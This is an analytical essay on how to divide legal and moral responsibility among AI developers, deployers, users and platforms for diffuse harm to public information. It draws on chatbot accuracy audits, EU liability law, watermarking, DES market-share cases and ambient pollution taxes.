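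The Owen value requires every contributor to belong to exactly one group, but a company can belong to several AI supply chains. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a few large companies, primarily Amazon, Microsoft and Google, appear at many points in many chains. A social media platform that carries articles from A, B and C also belongs to all three chains. If it counts as a group by itself in the threshold case, its share is 3.33. If its dealings with each system instead count as a separate member of that system's chain, it gets half of A's 5 units and half of B's, or 5 in all. Someone has to choose between these descriptions, and the platform would prefer the first because it gives the platform a smaller share.

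### Can the model itself bear a share?

A model can have a causal share, just as a faulty valve can account for part of a flood. But if a court assigned the model 2 of the 9 units, nobody would pay for those units. The model and its developer also should not count as two necessary contributors, because the developer contributes by building and releasing the model. Counting both would inflate the AI companies' share, as counting the developer and deployer separately did.

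Blame may be split differently from the causal shares. Suppose the developer had warned the deployer that the model was unreliable about medicine, and the deployer had removed the warning from its tool. Both companies were still necessary for the harm, but the deployer deserves most of the blame between them. The blogger is also to blame for posting a medical claim without checking it. Liability might be split differently again, because a court could order the developer to pay even though it took reasonable care.

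Most philosophers in this debate agree with Porter and colleagues that AI systems cannot bear blame. The usual reasons are that AI systems lack freedom, higher-level intentions and the ability to act for reasons (Buddeberg 2026, *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*). But a 2025 paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, reportedly from Pusan National University, supports distributing duties to AI systems as well as people.

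The case for giving the model a duty of its own is partly practical. A developer can't read millions of articles before they go out, but a model can check each claim against a medical database, attach its sources or refuse to write the article. One could assign this duty without supposing that the model deserves blame when it fails. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's similar idea of faultless responsibility, which aims to improve outcomes through feedback instead of distributing reward and punishment. If a system failed in its duty, people would correct it or switch it off.

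However, "duty" then means little more than "specification". A thermostat has the task of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but someone else has to notice when it doesn't and replace it. A company could also talk about its model's duties to draw attention away from its own. If a model had a duty to check its sources and didn't, the next question is why the developer released a model that doesn't. It seems clearer to say that developers have a duty to build models that perform these tasks, and deployers have a duty not to disable this behavior.

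Holding AI systems themselves legally liable faces further obstacles. A few years ago, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that AI and robots might one day become legal persons, but the European Commission never took up the idea. Custers and colleagues point out that a system would need money to pay compensation, and either enough of a conscience to make decisions or a representative to make them. The developer would presumably have to supply the money, and could limit its losses by supplying very little.

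In English law, an employer can be *vicariously liable* for an employee, meaning that it pays for the employee's wrongdoing even if it did nothing wrong itself. According to an English legal statement summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. If a journalist negligently writes the painkiller article, a victim with a valid claim may be able to sue the newspaper without proving that its managers were careless. If a model writes it, the victim can't rely on vicarious liability unless an employee used the model wrongfully. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, reports that the UKJT, an English legal taskforce, still considers existing common law sufficient for harm caused by AI, with courts extending earlier decisions by analogy.

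### Dividing by role instead of causal share

In the worked example, the user (a blogger) and the platform have equal causal shares because the harm requires both. But the platform could slow the spread of thousands of misleading articles with one change to its recommendation algorithm, while the blogger controls only a few articles. This difference in power matters more than their equal shares when the aim is to prevent harm from the next article.

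Buddeberg argues for a forward-looking responsibility that depends on power of this kind. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshop clothing. Young thought that everyone whose actions help sustain a structural injustice shares responsibility for overcoming it, including consumers and even the exploited workers. What each must do, in her view, depends on their position and power to act. Buddeberg combines this with Karl-Otto Apel's view that people are jointly responsible for identifying problems through public discussion and making sure that someone takes on solving them. Much of her article concerns injustices such as the treatment of workers who label training data, but she also worries about companies' growing control over public debate.

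When applied to public information, this view gives duties even to people who contributed nothing to the harm. For example, a reader who recognises that the painkiller article is false could report it, and a medical association could publish a correction. But the view doesn't determine how much anyone should do or pay, and "power to act" is vague enough that a platform could argue governments have more of it.

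Custers and colleagues come closer to a legal rule. They object to treating design, deployment and use as separate stages, because companies update AI systems continually and users' data helps to improve them. Responsibilities overlap where these stages meet, and no actor can escape responsibility just by blaming the next one. Custers and colleagues suggest assigning shares based on fault, the ability to prevent the harm, and benefit from the activity. In the case of the painkiller article, the blogger may be at fault, the platform could have limited the article's spread, and the deployer earned a subscription fee.

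They also distinguish a duty to notice a risk from a duty to fix it. For example, an engineer who discovers that a production process will damage the environment may be unable to fix the problem but should still report it. The deployer in the hypothetical example can't retrain the model, but it can tell the developer that the model keeps making up side effects. A partial duty like this would bring only partial liability.

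Custers and colleagues propose presuming everyone involved liable unless they can prove they had no control at all, then dividing liability in proportion to each actor's control or influence. For a diffuse harm, the first step would exclude hardly anyone, since even the blogger had some control. For the second step, they would leave courts to work out the actual shares case by case. They also acknowledge that suing ten partly liable defendants costs more than suing one. They saw the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made causation easier to prove, as a step toward their approach, but according to AIhub, the EU has since withdrawn it.

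*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* combines the two approaches by allocating responsibility according to contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are reasonable but can point to different actors. The blogger contributed the request and the decision to post, the developer knew the model's error rate, the deployer controlled the tool's instructions, and the platform could most easily have stopped the spread. Without weights for the four criteria, two judges could divide responsibility for the same harm very differently.

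Still, capacity is a useful check on where a law places duties. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act because a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it. The customer couldn't have changed the training or testing, and the provider would have had no obligations. Causal shares don't prevent this mistake, because a customer can be necessary for a harm and still be unable to do what the law requires. Causal shares are more useful for dividing the cost of past harm, since a powerful company that had nothing to do with an article shouldn't have to pay for it merely because it can afford to.

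### Making one company pay for everyone

A court can order compensation for a victim before anyone has agreed on the shares. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can recover the full loss from any one of the liable parties, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. The victim can't collect more than the full loss in total.

Suppose one person suffered all 9 units of harm, the model's developer, the user and the platform are all liable, and a court accepts their respective shares of 2, 3.5 and 3.5. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover all 9 from the platform. If the user is bankrupt, the platform gets back 2 from the developer and bears the other 7, unless the law makes the two companies share the user's portion. If each party were liable only for its own share, the victim would get 5.5. Joint and several liability protects the victim when a defendant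 can't pay, but the defendants still need a rule for dividing the damages among themselves.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), adopts this approach. It counts software as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. If a defective component makes a product harmful, the makers of the component and the product can be jointly and severally liable. For example, someone injured by a defective AI tool could claim full compensation from the deployer, even if the fault lay in the developer's model. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer under national law, unless the developer was a small enterprise and the deployer had waived this right by contract. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according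 to the European Parliament's official summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*.

A third party's involvement doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. If a defective model and a careless blogger together caused a covered injury, the model's developer could owe all the damages, whatever its Shapley share. The directive doesn't make an ordinary user liable. It also doesn't make a social media platform liable merely for spreading an article, since its provision on platforms concerns those where consumers buy from traders. The developer might therefore have to rely on other national rules to recover anything from the user or the platform.

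For the degradation of public information, all this is largely beside the point. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union limited compensation to three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except property that people use exclusively for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally.

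The directive's list of compensable damage doesn't include a less well-informed public. Purely economic losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves either. Only damage suffered by individual people counts, so a town whose residents no longer trust its health advice would have no claim. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but this doesn't add new types of damage. A diffuse informational harm therefore falls outside the directive, though other national liability laws remain in force and may still cover it.

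If a reader stopped taking a necessary painkiller because of the article and became seriously ill, the directive would cover that type of injury. The claim might still fail, because the directive does not count information as a product and excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. A court would have to decide whether the false article was mere information or a sign that the software was defective. It could compensate that reader, but not the many others whom the article left slightly more confused about painkillers.

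A legislature could extend joint and several liability to diffuse harms, perhaps by letting a public authority claim on everyone's behalf. The authority could then demand all 10 units from C's firm, even though C emitted only 2 units of misleading output. To recover the rest from A and B, the firm would need evidence of how much misleading output they emitted and how much harm it did.

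## Can each system's effect on public information be measured?

An inspector can estimate a factory's emissions from the amount of pollutant in each cubic metre of smoke and the volume of smoke. One could estimate a system's contribution to the degradation of public information in a similar way, but with five factors instead of two:

contribution = error rate × number of outputs × readers per day × days × effect per reading

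The error rate is the proportion of a system's outputs that mislead, and volume is the number of outputs. Reach is the number of readers each misleading item gets per day, and persistence is the number of days it lasts. The last factor is how much one reading changes what someone knows or trusts. The product of these factors is the harm in the linear case, but in other cases it is only an amount of harmful output, and working out the damage also requires the harm function.

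Most public evidence concerns the error rate, which is a poor guide to how many wrong answers a system produces. A chatbot that gets 10 percent of 100 million answers wrong produces 10 million wrong answers. Another that gets 40 percent of 5 million answers wrong has four times the error rate but produces only 2 million.

The same can happen with A, B and C. If each unit of output again stands for a million misleading items, these invented figures would give the usual 5, 3 and 2 units.

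| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50 million | 15 million | 5 million |
| Error rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Misleading items | 5 million | 3 million | 2 million |
| Total readers per item | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Misleading readings | 5 million | 3 million | 8 million |

C has the highest error rate, but A produces the largest number of misleading items. The last two rows cover a case in which A and B each answer one person at a time, while C's users post its articles online. In that case, C accounts for half of all readings of misleading items.

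The errors also multiply, so if each of the five factors could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of 32. Independent errors would partly offset each other, but the typical error would still be nearly fivefold. A court that only wants to divide harm in proportion to output has an easier job, because any factor that is the same for every system cancels out. If a wrong date does equal damage whichever chatbot supplies it, the court can work out each system's share without knowing how much damage that is, but it can't work out the total owed.

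### How often do the systems get things wrong?

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 common questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", in 14 languages. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, the journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer.

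| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

On accuracy alone, all four assistants had significant problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers. So Gemini was by far the worst if a missing or irrelevant source counts as a harm, and about average if it doesn't. With about 675 answers per assistant, chance could move an accuracy figure by 3 percentage points in either direction, or more if answers to the same question tend to fail together, so these figures don't support a firm ranking on accuracy. If one of the four gave the public far more wrong answers than another, the main reason would have been that it answered more questions.

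These figures may not describe ordinary use. The prompts included an instruction to rely on the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users give, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. Error rates also go out of date quickly. The share of BBC-assessed answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in the new study.

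Newer audits show how much the result depends on the test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports from six regional services, including the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish ones. The best systems were right more than 90 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy fell by 11–13 percent when they had to answer freely, as they do for real users.

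In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions from US voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, such as a registration deadline that was too late. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

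Claude and Copilot also produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the test. This doesn't measure their share of the errors that voters received, because voters don't divide their questions among chatbots as an auditor does. At the reported error rates, ChatGPT would give more wrong answers about voting than Claude if it handled more than about 3.3 times as many such questions. Only the companies can know whether it does.

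Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers ran some tests through an API, which lets software connect to the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the ordinary website and found similar results. The objection matters in principle because the system contributing to the harm is the model together with its product, and an API test may leave out much of the product.

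An audit by the startup Forum AI, published in May 2026, found much higher error rates than the October audit, which found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of all answers. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52 percent of Grok's. The two audits used different questions and tested partly different systems, and Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers. A regulator who charged companies by error rate would have to choose between methods whose headline results differ about sevenfold.

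Even a single chatbot can give different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to audit. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right, but some changed their answers from one day to the next. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

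All these audits count errors against a standard of perfect answers. Measuring the difference a chatbot makes also requires knowing what its users would have read instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports such a comparison, made jointly with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search results.

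For questions like these, a chatbot that replaces a search engine may therefore make its users better informed, even if it adds millions of false statements to the total. Its marginal contribution to the harm would then be negative. Google complained that such questions are rare, which is a fair objection to both the good and the bad results. NewsGuard's separate *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, but it tested them on ten false claims already in circulation. Neither figure is an error rate for everyday questions.

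### How much do they produce, and who reads it?

The best estimates of volume come from the public web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. Their main detector wrongly flags some human text and misses some AI text. On pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from AI, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. On one large benchmark of texts whose origin was known, it caught 72 percent of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36 percent of AI texts in other languages.

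Suppose these error rates apply to 1,000 English-only pages, of which 328 contain AI text, in line with the researchers' estimate for August 2026. The detector would flag about 236 of the 328 and miss about 92. It would also flag about 30 of the 672 human-written pages. A statistician who knows the error rates can correct the total, and Visokay and colleagues do this with a more elaborate model that accounts for language, page length and type of site. But the correction can't identify which of the flagged pages were written by humans.

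A corrected total doesn't separate A's pages from B's either, because the detector only distinguishes AI text from human text. The total also leaves out most chatbot answers, which never become web pages. The web total and the chatbot audits therefore measure largely different outputs, so multiplying one by the other would be a mistake.

Page counts also measure reach poorly. Visokay and colleagues sort websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important the linking sites are. The score can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. Across their samples since 2019, the most central sites held 4.2 percent of pages but would get 30.2 percent of this person's time, while the least central held 38 percent of pages and would get 21.3 percent. A page on a central site would therefore get about 13 times as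 much time as a page on a peripheral one. In August 2026, AI text was on 11.6 percent of pages in the central group and 27.5 percent in the peripheral group, so a count of pages probably overstates how much AI text people read.

Real people don't follow links at random. Surveys give a rough idea of how many now get news from AI directly. In research by the UK media regulator Ofcom, 21 percent of adults had used AI for news in the past month, and 13 percent had used ChatGPT, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. In these figures, someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who asks fifty a day.

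### How long do errors last, and what do they do to readers?

A wrong chatbot answer may disappear when the user closes the window, or it may stay on a website for years. The chatbot may also give the same wrong answer again. In 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them, and asked again afterwards. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing the new article, while others kept repeating the error. In the daily test, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

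Correcting a model doesn't correct the pages people have already made with it, so a firm that cut its error rate to zero would still contribute errors to public information for some time. Visokay and colleagues cite research by the company Graphite in which the AI-written share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Over much the same period, the AI share of all crawlable pages kept rising. The two studies cover different kinds of page, but AI text accumulating online would produce this pattern even if the flow of new AI text had stopped growing.

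The effect on readers is the least certain factor. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. A wrong answer presumably does more harm to people who wouldn't check it. In the same research, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. People's predictions about their own trust are weak evidence, but if they are right, a chatbot's mistakes can reduce trust in a news source that reported the story correctly.

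Stronger evidence comes from experiments, and not all of it concerns harm. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Chatbots can therefore have a lasting effect on beliefs, which increases both the harm that false answers might do and the value of true ones. But the study doesn't measure the damage from a single wrong date, which is very different from a persuasive conversation.

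Dolezal and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of AI text and factual accuracy across the web as a whole. That result doesn't show each system's effect either, because if one system made the web less accurate and another made it more accurate, overall accuracy would hardly change.

### Can anyone trace a misleading item to its system?

An investigator who found the false article about painkillers on a blog would have three main ways to work out which model wrote it: a watermark, provenance metadata, and the style of the text.

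A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. In a common design for a *watermark*, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each step, and the software makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of text without the watermark, about 100 would be green, give or take 7. The probability of getting 140 or more by chance is roughly one in 100 million. If every developer used a different key, the watermark would also identify which system wrote the text.

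Editing weakens the signal. If the blogger rewrites half of the text and half of the new words happen to be green, the count falls to about 120. Ordinary text reaches 120 about once in 350 cases, so checking billions of web pages would produce millions of false matches. A thorough paraphrase by another model may leave nothing to detect. Short factual answers are also hard to watermark, because a model that has to give the date of an election has little choice of words.

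*Provenance metadata* is a record of where a file came from, which the software attaches and signs cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. The leading standard is C2PA. Loth and colleagues note that a version released in December 2025 extended it to plain text. They also report the criticism that such a record proves where a file came from but not whether its content is true. This is a serious limitation for readers, but it matters less for dividing responsibility, because an investigator can check separately whether the article is false and needs the record only to learn who produced it. The bigger problem is that the blogger can copy the words into a new page without the record, and an investigator can't conclude anything from a missing record.

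*Statistical attribution* needs no cooperation from the developer. A classifier learns from examples which habits of wording distinguish one model from another. Light editing may leave some of these habits intact, but detectors already give conflicting results on whether AI was involved at all. Visokay and colleagues tried their two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model. One flagged 94 percent of them and the other 34 percent. Choosing among dozens of models, many of which change every few months, is harder.

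All three methods work less well for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. Software around the model usually applies the green-word rule and adds the signed record, and a user who controls that software can remove both. A developer can try to train a watermark into the model itself, but further training can weaken it. Further training also changes a model's style, and since anyone can produce a new variant, a classifier may not have been trained on the variant that wrote the article.

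When only some systems' output can be traced, the firms behind those systems can end up paying for harm that other systems caused. Suppose A and B watermark their output, but C is an open-weight model whose users don't. An investigator traces 5 units of harm to A and 3 to B, but can't trace the 2 that came from C. If a court divides the whole harm among the systems it can identify, A's firm pays for 6.25 units and B's pays for 3.75.

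Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026, and an amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply. It doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing. Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so the difficulty with open-weight models is technical rather than legal.

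Article 50 requires a mark to show that text is artificial, but not which system produced it. Full compliance would make the AI industry's total output much easier to estimate, but wouldn't show how much of it came from each of A, B and C. Visible labels could also do some harm. Loth and colleagues cite research by Nakano and colleagues (2026) in which disclosing AI authorship generally lowered people's trust in a text, though less among people who knew more about AI. If labels make readers discount accurate text as well as false text, labelling adds slightly to the loss of trust it is supposed to prevent.

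### When one system repeats another's mistake

Even if every sentence online were correctly labeled with the system that wrote it, the systems' contributions might still be impossible to separate, because new models train on text that earlier ones wrote, and chatbots search the web as they answer. Full Fact describes a Gemini model that falsely claimed King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. If another chatbot had written those articles, both systems would have contributed to the false answer.

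In the linear case, suppose that 1 of B's 3 units of output repeats false claims from A's pages, and that B would have answered correctly without them. The author labels still show 5, 3 and 2 units, but removing A would prevent 6 units of harm because it would also prevent B's repeated errors. The marginal contributions are therefore 6, 3 and 2, which add up to 11. The Shapley value splits the repeated unit between A and B, giving shares of 5.5, 2.5 and 2. Calculating either set of figures requires knowing what B would have said without A's pages, which watermarks don't record.

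When B finds a false claim through search, investigators can at least follow the links. When B learns the claim in training, it may have come from thousands of pages written by several systems and by people who believed it before any of those systems produced it. Marchal and colleagues call such connections informational interdependencies and warn of "epistemic drift" if AI agents increasingly rely on one another for information.

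Systems can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In the EBU study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. All three most likely relied on old information. Most of the models Full Fact tested identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real.

These examples can't show how common shared errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used standard tests rather than news questions, so the exact figure may not apply to news, but the results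 suggest that it would be a mistake to assume models' errors are independent.

Sometimes the common cause is outside the AI industry. A government that shapes the text that every model uses is a contributor, even if it runs no chatbot. Forum AI found that four chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as China's Global Times and Russia's RT, in 35 percent of answers about foreign policy. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because of that government's control over Chinese-language media.

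An auditor can test whether two systems share errors by asking both the same questions and comparing how often both fail with the rate expected by chance. Visokay and colleagues made this comparison for their two AI-text detectors. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. But they tended to miss the same AI text, so the researchers' estimate of how much AI text is on the web is probably somewhat low.

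For chatbots, overlap affects the harm as well as its measurement. With the invented error rates above, A is wrong 10 percent of the time and B 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 2 percent of questions, and their wrong answers may differ enough to make a user who asks both suspicious. If B makes every mistake that A makes, and gives the same wrong answer, that user is misled on 10 percent of questions despite having checked. Each chatbot's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of either one alone would not detect the difference.

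## What can be charged when single contributions cannot be observed?

If nobody can tell how much harm each system did, a court or regulator has to base its charges on something it can observe, such as a firm's sales or the total damage. Judges and economists found ways to do this for harm from medicines and for river pollution decades ago.

### Paying by market share

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Sindell later had a malignant bladder tumour and a precancerous condition, and blamed the drug. But DES injuries took many years to appear, about 200 companies had made the drug, and pharmacists used whatever brand was in stock. She couldn't say who had made her mother's pills, so the trial court dismissed her case.

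The Supreme Court of California revived *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) by four votes to three. It first considered an older case in which two hunters had negligently fired towards another man, who couldn't tell whose shot had hit his eye. Both hunters were held liable unless one could clear himself. But both were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 or so manufacturers. Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together. The court replied that manufacturers commonly rely on one another's methods, and that treating this as a joint plan would make almost any firm liable for its whole industry's defects. AI developers also copy one another, so the same reasoning would probably protect them from such a claim.

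In Sindell's case, the judges accepted market share in place of proof of causation. Sindell had to sue companies that together had sold a "substantial" share of the drug DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

The argument for this proxy depends on many cases. Suppose one company sold 30 percent of all DES, and the drug injured 1,000 women. The company's pills probably injured about 300 of them. If the company pays 30 percent of the damages in every case, it pays many women it never harmed, but its total bill is equivalent to 300 full awards, which is about right.

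The majority also thought that negligent companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the loss, and that companies could insure against it. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even if it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He was right about any single case, since the majority's defence holds only when all the cases are taken together.

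Nine years later, the New York Court of Appeals faced nearly 500 similar lawsuits when it decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). California's courts had by then spent years working out market shares. The New York court chose national shares because smaller markets were impractical, and accepted that payments wouldn't match the injuries each company had caused in New York. It based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large, so a company couldn't escape by proving that it hadn't made a particular woman's pills, for instance because its own had a distinctive shape. Each company owed only its own share, even if this left some victims without full compensation.

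New York's reasoning suits a diffuse harm better than California's. Each woman's injury came from one company's pills, and the only question was which company made them. When A, B and C degrade public information, all three may have contributed, and the question is how much, so a firm can't clear itself by showing that the harm came from another firm's product. Limiting each firm's liability to its own share also means that the developers of A and B don't pay for C's output if C's developer is beyond the court's reach.

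However, market share replaces only proof of causation, so a plaintiff must still prove fault. The Californian judges were choosing between an innocent plaintiff and companies that, she alleged, had not tested the drug properly or warned anyone about it. An AI firm that took every reasonable precaution could argue that the judges' reasoning doesn't apply to it. The New York judges called DES "a singular case", and courts in Missouri and Iowa refused to create any similar remedy.

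### When the products differ

All DES had the same formula, so a company's share of the pills was roughly its share of the danger. But AI systems have different error rates. The table uses the market-share rule to divide 10 units of harm among A, B and C, with the outputs and error rates invented for them earlier.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50 million | 15 million | 5 million |
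| Error rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of all outputs | 71.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Share of misleading outputs | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Bill by market share | 7.14 | 2.14 | 0.71 |

A, the most accurate system, pays 43 percent more than its misleading output would justify, while C pays about a third of what it should. C also has almost no reason to improve. If it halved its error rate, total harm in the linear case would fall from 10 units to 9, but its bill would fall only from 0.71 to 0.64.

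A court could weight market shares by error rates, although the audits of chatbots have produced conflicting estimates of those rates. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did something similar for DES, making each company liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the plaintiff, with market share as one piece of evidence. The New York Court of Appeals called this the most refined approach, but didn't want juries to repeat such an open-ended assessment in hundreds of cases. That concern is weaker for a diffuse harm, which would more likely lead to one public claim than to hundreds of private ones. Wisconsin's rule is probably the best of these for AI.

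Someone would still have to define the market. New York counted only DES sold for use in pregnancy. A court in an AI case might exclude computer code and private emails, which hardly affect public information, but only the companies know how much of their output falls into these categories.

Washington State's rule for DES gives companies a reason to reveal such data. It presumes that all defendants have equal shares until they prove otherwise, and those who can't prove their shares must cover the rest. If B's developer proved a share of 21.4 percent and the others proved nothing, the developers of A and C would each pay 39.3 percent. C's developer would have a strong reason to show that its share was only 7.1 percent. But if C were an open-weight model, its developer might have no records of how much people used it.

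### Charging everyone for the whole excess

Fertiliser and soil wash off many farms into the same river. A regulator can measure pollution in the water, but can't tell how much came from each farm, and the weather also affects the result. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every suspected polluter according to the total. She published the idea as a journal article in 1988. Karp calls this charge an "ambient tax", since it depends on the overall, or ambient, level of pollution. In its simplest form:

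payment by each polluter = rate × (actual total − target)

If the total is below the target, the payment is negative and each polluter receives a subsidy.

Suppose that each additional unit of misleading output does more harm than the last, and that a regulator sets a target of 6 units in total. At that level, harm rises at a rate of 1.2 per unit of output. Counting one unit of harm as one unit of money, the regulator charges each firm 1.2 for every unit of total output above the target. Actual output is 10 units, so each of the three firms pays 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. Together they pay 14.4, although the excess output caused only 6.4 units of harm (10 at actual output, minus 3.6 at the target).

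Charging each firm for the whole excess removes the temptation to leave the reductions to others. Suppose A could eliminate one unit of misleading output at a cost of 1. This would reduce A's bill by 1.2, so A would do it. If the regulator instead split a single charge of 4.8 equally among the firms, A would save only 0.4 and would leave the output in place. The firms can also avoid paying anything by cutting output to the target.

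The regulator doesn't have to tell anyone how to make the cuts, which Segerson considers an advantage. A might retrain its model, and B might make its tool check sources.

The charge is nevertheless hard on C, which pays the same 4.8 as A despite emitting less than half as much. Even if C stayed in business and eliminated all its misleading output, it would pay 2.4, because A and B would still emit 8 units. Segerson suggests charging polluters different rates and adding a fixed penalty for missing the target. A lower rate gives C less reason to cut its output, so the fixed penalty has to provide the rest of the incentive. She also warns that different rates could count as illegal taxation.

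An ambient charge could also reward firms for merging or colluding. If A and B merged and paid as one firm, their joint bill would fall from 9.6 to 4.8 without any improvement in their products. If all three firms colluded, they might cut output too far, because each unit they eliminated below the target would earn them 3.6 in subsidies but prevent less than 1.2 units of harm.

In John Spraggon's laboratory experiments, published in 2002, charges and subsidies of this kind brought groups close to the target, though individuals often chose more or less than the theory predicted. Such schemes are rarely used outside the laboratory. In the Everglades, Florida gave farmers credits against a land tax if phosphorus from the whole farming area fell by more than the law required. Phosphorus did fall, but farmers also had to adopt cleaner practices, so it is hard to know how much the credits helped.

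A regulator may not need to collect the charge. Segerson and Wu (2006) consider threatening polluters with a charge they can avoid by cutting pollution voluntarily. Whether the cheapest set of cuts is the only possible equilibrium depends on how the tax is designed and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003), an earlier version of their paper, also mentions taxes on inputs such as fertiliser. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a tax on computing power, but this would have the same weakness as market shares, because accurate and inaccurate answers can use the same amount of computing power.

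The bigger difficulty for AI is finding something to measure. A regulator might ask fact-checkers to assess a random sample of what people read each month. The result would also depend on human rumours and government propaganda, much as readings from a river depend on the weather. On average, this wouldn't weaken the incentive from a charge per unit, but it would make the bills erratic. If a rumour with no connection to AI raised the reading by 3 units, each firm would owe another 3.6. Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that months with more AI text had more false statements, so a charge on the rate of false statements might have had little to do with what AI firms did.

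The regulator would also need to know how harm depends on output. If harm stops rising once output reaches 4 units, a charge that cuts output from 10 to 6 does not reduce harm. Segerson acknowledges that setting the rates requires estimates of the damage, the cost of reducing pollution, and each polluter's effect on the total. Hydrologists can at least model how water carries pollution from a field to a river.

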